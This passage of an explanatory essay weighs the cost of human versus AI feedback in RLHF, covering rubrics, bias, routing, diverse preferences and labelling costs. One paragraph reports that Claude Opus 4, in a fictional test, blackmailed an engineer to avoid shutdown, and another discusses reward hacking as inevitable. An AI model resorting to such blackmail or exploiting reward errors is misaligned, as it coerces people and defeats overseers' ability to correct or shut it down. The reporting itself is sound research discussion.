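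A judge this cheap can also replace the reward model. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues had the judge score every new reply from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a model trained with a reward model and a judge of the same size. One likely reason is that the reward model had learned only from the starting model's replies, while the judge could assess new kinds of reply as they appeared.

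### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good reply to a particular prompt. The judge scores the reply on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average, as in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026):

$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here sᵢ(y) is the score of reply y on criterion i, and wᵢ is that criterion's weight. A rubric for an email to a supplier might give a weight of 3 to stating the right part and quantity, 2 to asking for a delivery date and 1 to politeness. An email that meets the first two criteria but is rude scores 5/6, or 0.83.

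According to Lambert, the use of rubrics rose in late 2024 and 2025, when developers wanted to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. Models usually write the rubrics, often a separate one for each prompt. In one set of instructions for science questions, the model writes 7 to 20 criteria based on the question and an ideal answer.

The workshop owner's reward function is a short rubric, but she can't write down its weights, and a model that writes them for her is guessing. Human comparisons can test the guess. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a rubric writer by rewarding it when its rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) revises or discards any rubric that fails to reproduce the human choice. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric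 Rewards* (2026) addresses scoring instead, training its judge on the median score from several leading models. The median limits the effect of an outlying score from one model, but doesn't correct an error that most of the models share.

### What developers do now

Leading developers use both human and AI feedback but publish little about the proportions. Lambert reports that NVIDIA has combined human comparisons from the data company Scale AI with model feedback, and that companies across the industry see human data as a major advantage over competitors. OpenAI has trained reasoning models such as o1 to refer to its written safety policies.

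Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes training meant to give the model the values in the company's constitution. Anthropic still pays crowd workers to choose between replies, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

The constitution is now used for more than instructing a judge. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* explains that most alignment training for the Claude 4 models used ordinary RLHF data from chats, with no examples of a model using tools. This data did not prepare the models to act as agents. In a test with a fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down up to 96% of the time.

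Anthropic then tried training on examples written by a model. Examples of good behaviour in similar situations cut the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the values behind the behaviour, the rate fell to 3%. A different set, in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well with one twenty-eighth of the text. Anthropic also trains on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Humans contribute mostly the principles and the choice of situations, so counting comparisons misses much of their input.

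### Noise and bias

The main objection to AI feedback is that the judging model passes on its own errors and preferences. Collecting more answers averages out noise, which scatters them around the right value, but not bias, which pushes them in the same direction every time. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and model data is the opposite. One known bias is that models tend to prefer their own replies to those of other models.

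Suppose the workshop assistant drafts a plain and a flattering version of each email. People would prefer the plain version in 55% of pairs, but a judge with a taste for flattery picks it in only 48%. If someone uses n answers to estimate how often people prefer the plain version, the typical error is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where b is the bias and p is how often the rater, human or machine, picks the plain version. With 1,000 unbiased human answers, the typical error is 1.6 percentage points, and the majority favours the right style more than 99.9% of the time. With a million machine answers, the noise is only 0.05 points, but the estimate settles at 48%. It is 7 points too low and almost certain to favour the wrong style. The million answers could also cost more, since they come to $10,000 at one cent each, compared with $1,000 for the human answers at $1 each.

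The size of the bias determines how many human answers an unlimited supply of machine answers is worth.

| Judge's bias | Human answers with the same typical error |
|---|---|
| 7 points | about 50 |
| 3 points | 275 |
| 1 point | about 2,500 |
| 0.3 points | 27,500 |

Averaging repeated answers from the same judge does not reliably help. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 randomly varied answers, the judge's agreement with people fell from 78% to between 73% and 76%. Bai and colleagues, however, got a small improvement from averaging five.

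### Replies to the objection

A biased judge can still be the better choice when there are many questions and few human answers. If the 1,000 human answers were spread over 100 questions, each question would get ten, and the typical error from human noise would be about 16 points, which is larger than the judge's bias of 7 points.

Human answers are biased too. Anthropic's raters taught its earlier assistant to be evasive, and the owner in an earlier example usually missed the sentence that committed her to a large minimum order. A model judge that reads every sentence might catch it.

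Better models should also make fewer errors. In the summary task, agreement with people rose from 63% for Lee and colleagues' smallest judge to 78% for their largest. But even a more capable judge won't account for the owner's avoidance of suppliers who pay their staff late unless her records show it or someone states it in a principle, a rubric or an answer.

Developers can also measure the bias and subtract it. In the flattery example, people and the judge could both answer the same 1,000 pairs. The average difference between their answers estimates the bias, which the developer can subtract from the average of the million machine answers. The benefit depends on how often the judge and people agree on individual pairs. At 78% agreement, the typical error is 1.5 points, hardly better than the 1.6 points from the human answers alone. At 90% agreement, it is 1.0 point, which would take about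 2,600 human answers without the judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes recent work that proves guarantees for combining many biased machine labels with a few good human ones. Lee and colleagues found that simply pooling the two kinds of labels brought no improvement over human labels alone.

### Sending the hard questions to people

Another remedy is routing, in which a model labels the easy pairs and people label the ones the model probably got wrong. Lambert notes that in studies with broader tests, this kind of mixture tends to work better than AI feedback alone.

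*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) combines labels from GPT-4o with human answers. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs. If the reply that GPT-4o chose scores much higher, the label fits the general pattern and is probably right. If the other reply scores much higher, the method reverses the label without asking anyone. People answer pairs that fall just short of the cutoff for reversal, where the other reply leads by a smaller margin or the two score about the same.

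A new reward model then trains on the human answers and the most trustworthy machine labels. Each human answer is repeated several times in the training data so that the far more numerous machine labels don't outweigh it. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

Routing matched full human labelling using 6% of the human labels for dialogue and 7% for summaries. The table shows how often another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's.

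| Source of labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% from people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% from people on routed pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Without human answers, five rounds of retraining left the reward model's accuracy at about 75%, where it had started. Accuracy rose to only 76% when Xu and colleagues included human answers but did not repeat them or remove doubtful machine labels.

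Real raters might have to label more than 6% or 7% of the data. The final reward models matched the recorded human choice on about 92% of dialogue pairs and 90% of summary pairs in the test data. If two people agree 77% of the time, even a perfect model of their preferences could match one person's answers only about 87% of the time, so the labels in this experiment seem to have been more consistent than individual answers usually are. With noisier raters, some apparent machine errors would be human mistakes, and some of the answers meant to correct the judge would be wrong.

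Routing can also miss the biases that matter most. If GPT-4o consistently preferred flattering answers, the reward model would learn that preference and confidently agree with the wrong labels, so those pairs would never be sent to people. Xu and colleagues guard against this by asking people about a small sample of the confident labels, less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 answers for 100,000 pairs. If 2% of the confident labels were wrong, even a random sample of 100 would have a 13% chance of containing no errors, and one or two errors might look like random mistakes. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 errors, probably enough for someone to notice that they all involved flattery.

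## More people, more tasks and changing preferences

People can also give conflicting answers because they want different things. The counts so far assume that every answer is a noisy report of one reward function that never changes.

### One reward for three groups

Suppose a company sells the ordering assistant to many workshops, whose owners form three equal groups. One group wants parts fast, one wants them cheap and one wants them from local suppliers. For a typical order, each group's favourite option is worth 4 to that group and nothing to the others. A compromise is worth 1.2 to everyone.

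| Option | Speed group | Savings group | Local group | Reward fitted to pooled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheap | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Local | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Compromise | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.13 |

When owners choose between the fast and the cheap option, the speed group almost always picks fast, the savings group almost always picks cheap, and the local group picks at random. The pooled answers therefore split 50:50. The compromise beats each of the other options 53% of the time, because it wins 77% of the time in two groups and 6% of the time in the third. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rewards in the last column reproduce these pooled percentages exactly. They make the four options look nearly equal, which is wrong for every group. Because the fit is perfect, the company has no reason to suspect that the groups exist.

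An assistant that always takes the highest-scoring option would choose the compromise, which gives every owner a regret of 2.8. Even if all owners had to get the same option, the other three would be better, with an average reward of 1.33. At the error rates used earlier, establishing that the compromise beats the fast option takes about 2,000 pooled answers. Nine answers from the speed group alone would show that this group prefers the fast option.

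Pooling can also produce a ranking that contradicts a majority preference. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green and green above blue, while three rank blue above red and red above green. Red wins seven pairwise comparisons and blue wins six, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks red first, although three of the five people prefer blue. Blue would rank first if green were left out of the comparisons.

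Theorists measure the loss by distortion, the best average reward that a single policy for everyone could achieve, divided by the average reward people actually get. In the workshop example it is 1.33/1.2, or 1.11. For rewards between 0 and 4, a bound in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) implies that choosing the option with the most pooled wins has a distortion of at most 4.3. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows that if each person answers once and the system knows nothing useful about who they are, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.1 for rewards in this range, however many people answer.

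### Many answers from few people

A company that asks the same few people again and again learns mostly about those people. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, prove an error bound for m raters who each give n answers. When m is large, the bound is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}\right)}$$

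V_between measures how much people differ from one another, and V_within measures how much one person's results vary from question to question. Collecting more answers from each person shrinks only the V_within term.

The same formula gives the typical error of a simple poll. Suppose half of all customers pick plain emails over flattering ones 70% of the time, and the other half do so 30% of the time. InstructGPT's human answers came from about 40 contractors. If 40 people gave 250 answers each in this poll, the typical error in the overall share would be 3.2 percentage points, about the same as if 245 people answered once each. More answers from the same 40 people would barely reduce it, but with 10,000 people answering once each, it would be 0.5 points.

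Replacing people with models makes such differences easier to overlook. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on almost 80% of pairs, and model annotators on more than 90%. Models may agree more because they make fewer mistakes, but we can learn little from their agreement about how widely customers differ.

### Learning groups separately or together

Learning ten weights to within 0.01 takes on the order of 100,000 comparisons, by the earlier single-person bound. The company would need about 300,000 comparisons to learn the weights of three groups separately, and about 100 billion to do the same for a million individuals.

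Groups usually overlap, since a customer belongs to a country, an industry and a size of business. Twenty overlapping groups can produce about a million combinations, far too many to learn one by one. Brodkey and colleagues give an algorithm that learns a single policy for all the groups and counts each person's answer towards every group they belong to. The number of answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. For a 5% chance of failure, going from 10 groups to 1,000 less than doubles the number of answers needed.

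Small groups still require many answers, because the total also grows in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share. A guarantee that covers a group with 1% of customers takes 100 times as many answers overall as one for the whole population. If the company split its customers into 1,000 equal, non-overlapping groups, each would have a 0.1% share, and the total would again grow at least in proportion to the number of groups. The company also has to choose the groups in advance. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that served everyone alike.

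Barreto and colleagues personalise the reward instead. They write person h's reward as

$$r_h(x, y) = \phi(x, y) \cdot w_h$$

where φ is a list of features that everyone shares and w_h is that person's weights on them. A neural network learns the features from many people's answers. For a new person, only the weights remain to be learned.

A test of this method used 500 simulated users, who each had a like or dislike for every one of 13 properties of a reply, such as its length or its number of adverbs. About 30 comparisons were enough to adapt the model well to a new user. There are 8,192 possible combinations of these preferences, so identifying a user's combination takes at least 13 yes-or-no answers, even if the properties are already known. The simulated users never made mistakes, so real people would probably have to answer more questions.

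The training data must record who gave each answer. Barreto and colleagues fitted personal weights to the features of an ordinary reward model trained on pooled answers. This didn't improve its predictions of new users' choices, apparently because pooling had removed the features on which people differed.

*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) cites evidence that a few underlying factors often explain most of the variation between people. Suppose a company describes the preferences of each of its million customers with 1,000 weights, but ten factors are enough to describe how those weights vary. The company then has to learn 10,000 numbers that define the factors and ten for each customer, instead of a billion weights. The total still grows with the number of customers, but the system has to learn only about a hundredth as much from each one.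 *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one model can infer a new person's reward from a few examples placed in its input.

### The RLHF trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that no form of RLHF can be representative, tractable and robust at once. They call a policy ε-representative if the learned estimate of its average value to the population is within ε of the true average. A method is tractable if the samples and computing it needs grow no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A policy is δ-robust if its average value stays above a set minimum with probability at least 1 − δ under disturbances such as corrupted answers or a shift in what users ask.

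According to Sahoo and colleagues, achieving ε below 0.01 and δ below 0.001 for a global population requires a number of operations that grows as 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions that describe the context. For d = 50, that is about 10^15 operations. They also estimate that developers collect 1,000 to 10,000 samples from similar annotators, while true global representation would require 10 million to 100 million samples.

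The paper announces a proof but states the main bound without deriving it, and its limitations section refers to "complexity sketches" that may overstate the costs. The definitions don't lead to these numbers either. Representativeness concerns a single average, and the accuracy of a poll hardly depends on the size of the population. A random sample of about 10,000 people is enough to estimate a share to within one percentage point 95% of the time, whether the population is one city or the whole world. The larger estimate would make sense if 1,000 to 10,000 cultural groups each needed 10,000 answers, but the definition doesn't require that. In the three-group example, a company that correctly estimated the compromise's average value at 1.2 would satisfy the definition while serving every group badly.

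The definition of robustness concerns random disturbances, but the argument for intractability requires a policy to behave well under the worst one. If a policy passed tests on 3,000 random disturbances, the company could be 95% confident that it fails on at most 0.1% of such disturbances. The exponential figure seems to depend on every combination of circumstances needing separate treatment, as it would for an owner whose tastes could be anything.

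The estimate of current practice is also too low if it counts comparisons, since Stiennon and colleagues had already collected 64,832 in 2020. The paper's concern about who gives the answers is better founded, since InstructGPT used about 40 contractors. The paper suggests compromises such as agreeing on a core of perhaps 30 values, defending only against plausible disturbances, and asking people mainly about questions they disagree on.

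### Agreement on many tasks

Aran Nayebi's work on the same problem does contain worked proofs. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) introduced a framework for measuring how long people and AI systems take to coordinate. The later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), considers N agents, human and artificial, who must agree on M tasks. Each task has D possible states of the world and an objective that gives every state a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the state, exchange messages and update their beliefs rationally. They agree when, for every task, any two agents' expected values differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

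In the worst case, any method of communication takes at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log \frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

bits, even if the agents have unlimited computing power. The logarithm is the same as in the count of perfect answers per weight, and N² reflects the number of pairs of agents. With ε at 0.01, ten tasks and five agents take about 1,700 bits, ignoring constants. A thousand tasks and 100 agents take about 66 million.

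That growth is not exponential unless M grows exponentially, as it would if every state of the world needed its own objective. Fifty yes-or-no facts about a situation give about 10^15 possible states.

Limited computing power can also make the number of samples needed grow exponentially. Nayebi considers agents who learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples. If their beliefs differ only about an event with a probability of one in a million, they need about a million samples to come across it. In Nayebi's worst case, the difference in beliefs is as small as e^(−D), where D is the number of states, so the number of samples grows as e^D. With only 50 states, that is about 5 × 10^21 samples. An event this rare barely affects the average of a quantity that lies between 0 and 1, so this result matters mainly when the event would be catastrophic.

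Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a system exploits errors in its reward, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces because finite samples miss rare and harmful states. As a remedy, Nayebi proposes seeking agreement on a small set of values and concentrating questions and tests on situations where safety is at stake. One candidate value is corrigibility, meaning that a system accepts correction and lets people shut it down. A comparable rule for the workshop assistant might be never to commit the owner to more than a set sum without her approval.

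The lower bound applies to agents who must all agree on a shared objective. The company's assistant can learn from each owner separately, without the owners having to agree. The requirement then grows with N instead of N².

### How much structure pretrained models supply

These exponential requirements arise when answers about one situation give almost no information about another. Real preferences are more regular. For example, an owner who dislikes late deliveries of bolts will probably dislike late deliveries of screws, and a language model has learned from ordinary text that the two are similar. RLHF has improved models with tens of thousands of comparisons, which would have been impossible if every situation needed its own answers.

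Nayebi's own mathematics shows how much a shared starting point could save. For one broad class of methods, the lower bound is

$$M N^2 \left(D\nu + \log \frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)$$

where ν is the distance between the agents' initial beliefs. With a million states and ν at 0.5, the first term in the brackets is 500,000, and the second is less than 7. If training on human writing reduced ν to 0.00001, the first term would fall to 10. Nobody has measured ν for a real model and its users, so this is an illustration of the formula and not an estimate.

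A particular user's preferences can't be inferred from general knowledge alone. Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten answers from a simulated user and asked them to predict the user's other answers. Neither did better than chance, while the model with shared reward features, trained on other simulated users, was right about 70% of the time. Simulated preferences such as a liking for adverbs are odd, and newer models might do better with real people. But the result suggests that pretraining helps least with people who have unusual tastes.

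It may also help little with rare, unrecorded exceptions, such as a cheap supplier that an owner avoids because of an old dispute.

### Preferences that change

A company can stop collecting feedback once its estimate of a fixed reward function is good enough, but if preferences drift, earlier answers go out of date and it has to keep gathering new ones.

Suppose the company wants to know what share of its customers currently prefer plain emails, with a typical error of 2 percentage points. If the share is near one half and never changes, 625 answers are enough. If it rises by 1 point a week, answers from the last W weeks are W/2 weeks old on average, so the estimate lags by W/2 points. With r answers a week, the typical error in percentage points is

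$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{W}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{2500}{rW}}$$

A longer period reduces the noise but increases the lag. The best choice is about 2.3 weeks, which requires roughly 400 answers a week, or 21,000 a year. To halve the error to 1 point, the company needs about 3,250 answers a week, eight times as many, because it needs four times as many recent answers and has half as long to collect them. The required rate falls in proportion to the drift, to about 30 answers a week if the share rises by 1 point every 13 weeks.

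If the company knew that the share would keep rising at the same speed, it could correct for the lag and ask less. If it stopped asking, its estimate would be off by 20 points after 20 weeks. The fast-learning theorems described earlier don't apply here because they assume a fixed reward.

*Controllable AI* (2026) describes research that gives older answers exponentially less weight, which is a more gradual approach than using only recent ones. In theory and in fine-tuning experiments, this kept regret bounded while standard DPO got worse. The KL penalty does not update an outdated reward.

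### Changed minds and inconsistent answers

People often contradict their earlier answers, but much of this may be noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person answered 60 questions in each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of these questions came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated questions 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

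Some participants seemed to change how they decided. Models fitted to different sessions from the same person agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). For the least consistent participants, the error of a model trained on one session rose over later questions in three of four tests. Others came to rely more on the factor they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could reflect tiredness or a clearer view of what matters, and that one cannot tell which from choices alone.

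Other studies find even less consistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart, and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. They did so for 74% of the pairs where they had first called one reply much better, and 59% of those where they had called it slightly better. In *DRACULA* (2026), 18 users chose which steps a research assistant should take, then chose again five months later. Their new choices predicted the old ones with a score of 0.67 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and extra choices. GPT-5 scored 0.66 using each user's history.

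If drift were the main cause, people should be much less consistent after five months than after three days. These two studies used different tasks and measures, so comparing them can't test this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) provides more direct evidence from 44 cases where people rated identical content differently. In 57% of them, it judged that the person had no real opinion, and in 32%, that several standards could reasonably apply. Only one case looked like a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

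A person may also answer differently after finding out how a choice turned out. The owner might prefer a cheap supplier until the parts fail. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that judgements collected during an interaction can mislead when the consequences come later. Here, the company would learn more by asking her a month after the order than by asking her more often on the day she places it.

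How many answers a company needs depends on whether customers' inconsistency is noise or a change in their preferences. If it is noise, old answers remain useful. To find out, the company could repeat some questions on the same day and others months later. If customers repeat their earlier choice 80% of the time in both cases, there is little sign that their preferences have changed. If the later figure is 65%, the company needs fresh answers. It may be able to keep the shared features and update only each person's weights, but with a million customers making 30 comparisons each per year, that would still take 30 million answers a year.

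## What the answers cost a business

The cost of human answers depends on how many a company needs, how long each one takes, and who gives them.

### Answers times minutes times wage

A company can estimate the cost of n usable answers as

$$C = \frac{n}{k}\cdot\frac{m}{60}\cdot w\cdot v + F$$

where k is the share of answers good enough to keep, m is the number of minutes per answer and w is the hourly wage. A company that buys answers from a vendor pays more than the wages, so v is the price it pays for each dollar that reaches a rater. F is the fixed cost of writing guidelines, setting up quality control and retraining the model.

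Published data supply some of these numbers. The median advertised wage for AI training work was $50 an hour on December 5, 2026, based on 3,262 rates, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*. For an expert wage, one can take $180 an hour, the median that the recruiter Handshake AI advertised for medicine and nursing in AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that the vendor Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to its contractors, which makes v about 1.5.

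The other numbers here are assumptions. A comparison takes five minutes, the company throws away one answer in five, and the fixed costs are $150,000 (three employees for six weeks at $150 an hour, plus $42,000 for computing).

| Usable comparisons | Wage | Hours of rating | Vendor's bill | Total with fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $50 | 2,083 | $156,000 | $306,000 |
| 20,000 | $180 | 2,083 | $563,000 | $713,000 |
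| 200,000 | $50 | 20,833 | $1.56 million | $1.71 million |
| 200,000 | $180 | 20,833 | $5.63 million | $5.78 million |

A usable comparison costs $7.81 at the ordinary wage and $28.13 at the expert wage. DeepMind measured a tenfold gain in data efficiency with a simulated rater. If that gain also held for people, it would save $1.4 million at the ordinary wage, but the total cost would fall only 5.6-fold because the fixed costs would stay the same.

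The cost depends most on how many minutes each comparison takes. At the ordinary wage, a one-minute comparison costs $1.56 and an hour-long one costs $94. Two short emails might take a minute to compare, and two long contracts could easily take an hour.

Businesses pay for some answers they never use. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes a typical small contract of about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers answers in weekly batches for six weeks. The company and the vendor spend the first weeks refining the instructions, and the company throws away more of the early batches than the later ones. It hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If its training software isn't ready by then, it still has to buy more comparisons, which may be less useful because they compare replies from an outdated model. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on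 data they never used in a final model.

### When another answer is worth its price

A company should stop asking when the next answer would cost more than it is worth. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, turn this into a rule for a robot that learns a person's reward weights. Before each question, the robot looks for the question Q that maximises

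$$I(Q) - c(Q)$$

where I(Q) is the information it expects from the answer and c(Q) is the cost of asking. The cost can include the person's time, or how many similar questions she has already seen. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the robot should stop if and only if this maximum is negative.

The expected information from an answer equals the assistant's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty when she gives it. Suppose the workshop owner picks the email she prefers 90% of the time. If the assistant has no idea which of two emails she prefers, her answer provides 0.53 bits on average. If it is already 87.5% sure, her answer provides 0.25 bits, and if it is 99% sure, only 0.025 bits. If a bit is worth $50 to the company, these answers are worth $26.55, $12.65 and $1.24. At $7.81 per answer, the company should buy the first two but not the third.

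Bıyık and colleagues also prove that a robot that collects demonstrations before choosing its questions learns at least as much as one that collects them afterwards. For a business, this suggests starting with records it already has, such as past orders and emails, and paying for answers only about what the records leave unclear.

The rule leaves open what a bit is worth, and a bit that never changes the assistant's behaviour is worth nothing. A business could instead value an answer by how much it reduces losses in later use. Suppose each order loses $1/√n on average after the assistant has learned from n answers, so the loss is 10 cents after 100 answers and one cent after 10,000. If the assistant will handle T orders and an answer costs c, the total cost is

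$$\frac{T}{\sqrt{n}} + c\,n$$

which is lowest when n = (T/2c)^(2/3). With a million orders and answers at $7.81, the company should buy 1,600 answers. They cost $12,500, and the remaining mistakes cost $25,000. With 100 million orders it should buy about 34,500 answers, 22 times as many. The combined cost of answers and mistakes then falls from 3.75 cents per order to 0.81 cents.

In *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) study an agent that can keep asking questions while it works. At each step, it either takes one of N actions or asks the person about one of them. Each action has two possible outcomes, and the agent has to learn how likely each outcome is and how much the person likes it. An action adds between 0 and 1 to the total reward on average, and a question subtracts 1. The agent never sees its reward, so it can only find out what the person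 wants by asking.

Several simple strategies lose a fixed amount per step on average, however long the agent runs. An agent that asks a question every 100 steps forever loses at least 0.01 per step. An agent that explores only at the start may settle on the wrong action and repeat it forever. Thompson sampling, which takes each action with the probability that it is the best one, never asks a question, because a question always costs more than any action.

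Information-directed sampling avoids these problems by choosing what to do so as to minimise

$$\frac{(\text{expected regret})^2}{\text{information gained}}$$

Regret here includes the cost of questions, so a question that earns nothing itself can still be worth asking if it reveals a lot. Jeon and Van Roy prove that total regret grows at most as T^(3/4) over T steps, ignoring a logarithmic factor, so average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The guarantee is very loose. With 16 actions, it stays above 1 per step for about the first 20 billion steps. In simulations with 16 actions, total regret was much lower, at roughly 16√T, which would be 0.016 per step after a million steps.

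The result against asking everything first assumes a fixed number of questions as use grows. In the calculation with T orders, the company also asks everything first, but it asks more questions when it expects more orders, so its cost per order keeps falling. Asking during use also means the company needn't predict how many orders there will be. If preferences drift, the company has to keep asking during use anyway.

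### The argument that alignment is cheap

One can argue from these costs that alignment will never be a large expense. The number of answers needed grows slowly as people's wishes become more complex, and the price of a person's time limits what each answer costs. A developer pays for the answers once, while millions of customers use the resulting model. The cost per customer would therefore be negligible, and the developer would have little financial reason to skimp.

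Early evidence supported this view. In the 2022 InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues reported that pretraining GPT-3, the model they started from, had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does 10¹⁵ calculations per second.) Training it to imitate demonstrations took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning run took 60, adding 1.8% in total. They concluded that alignment was cheap relative to pretraining. However, these figures leave out the contractors' time. If ranking the replies to each prompt took 15 minutes and contractors earned $50 an hour, 33,000 prompts would cost about $410,000 in wages.

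A year later, Meta reported in its Llama 2 paper that it had collected about 1.4 million human comparisons, 22 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries in 2020. At $7.81 each, they would cost about $11 million, which is a lot for most businesses, though not for one of Meta's size.

The number of answers needed grows only in proportion to the number of known features. It usually grows faster than proportionally with the precision required, and guarantees for small groups raise it steeply.

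Developers also have to collect new comparisons when they change their models. Lambert notes that comparisons work best when the replies come from a recent version of the model in training, and Meta collected its comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Older comparisons still contain information about what people want, but less about the new model's particular faults.

Hourly wages for human feedback seem to have a limit. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, gives advertised rates of $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Surge AI has offered start-up chief executives and venture capital partners up to $1,000 an hour, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of an earlier Bloomberg report. The advertisements don't show how many people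 earned these rates. Rates also vary widely for similar work. AITraining.jobs found platform medians from $24 to $300 for roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents.

The time per answer has no such limit, so the price of an answer can keep rising with the difficulty of the question. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a project on which several hundred people wrote questions for a chatbot, an ideal reply to each, and a detailed list of what made the reply ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Three hours of an attorney's time at $400 an hour cost $1,200 before any mark-up, about 150 times as much as the five-minute comparison.

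A developer can spread the cost of feedback across its customers. If a million customers use a model trained on 200,000 expert comparisons, the $5.78 million bill comes to $5.78 each. Vendors can spread the cost further by selling the same data to several developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes description of standardised datasets that vendors can offer to more than one buyer.

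A firm that wants a model to follow its own standards cannot share the cost in this way. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that an agent must learn both how people generally do a task and how a particular company does it, given that company's systems, policies and "quality bar". He says an agent without both fails in production. Foody has an interest in making this claim because Mercor sells the training that would fix the problem, but the distinction is sound. A general model may have learned how to write a contract but not which risks a particular law firm refuses to accept.

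Suppose a law firm's own attorneys compare 5,000 pairs of contract clauses, at 20 minutes per pair and $400 an hour. That costs $667,000, or $6,670 for each of 100 attorneys. If the general model already represents the features on which law firms differ, the firm might need only about 30 comparisons, the number that was enough for Barreto and colleagues' simulated users. Those would cost $4,000, much less than the $150,000 of fixed costs assumed above. Written policies can reduce the number further if the firm can put its standards into words.

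Some firms have paid far more than $4,000. Alex Ratner, who runs the labelling company Snorkel AI, said in *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (Goldman, 2024) that corporate customers can spend millions of dollars on labelling and other data tasks, and that they must relabel data over time to keep it current. The chief executive of CareYaya, which was building an AI trainer for dementia caregivers, said its labelling costs had risen 40% in a year because it needed specialists. To lower those costs, the company was recruiting healthcare students and college professors. These figures come from a few interviews, one of them with a vendor, and cover every kind of labelling.

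So the argument is strongest for a developer that teaches one model widely shared standards, and much weaker for a firm whose standards are unusual, hard to write down and often revised.

### What developers spend on human data

The best-known estimate of current costs suggests that human data is already more expensive than computing, by one narrow measure. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by Zhu and Kang, compares the total estimated 2024 revenue of major labelling companies, such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total reported computing cost of the final training runs for leading models of that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-405B. The labelling total was about 3.1 times the computing total.

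The two totals cover different things. The vendors' revenue comes from all their customers and includes work on unreleased models and work unrelated to language models, such as labelling images for self-driving cars. The computing total leaves out experiments, failed runs and the purchase of hardware. If experiments and failed runs cost twice as much as the final runs, including them would reduce the ratio to about 1.0. If, in addition, only half of the vendors' revenue came from training language models, the ratio would be about 0.5. The ratio could also be too low, because the estimate omits raters whom developers employ directly.

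Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, written around the release of Llama 3.1 in 2024, put the data cost of fine-tuning a model at $10 million or more, but still called human data cheap compared with computer chips. Developers buy chips for much more than the final training run, which helps explain the difference.

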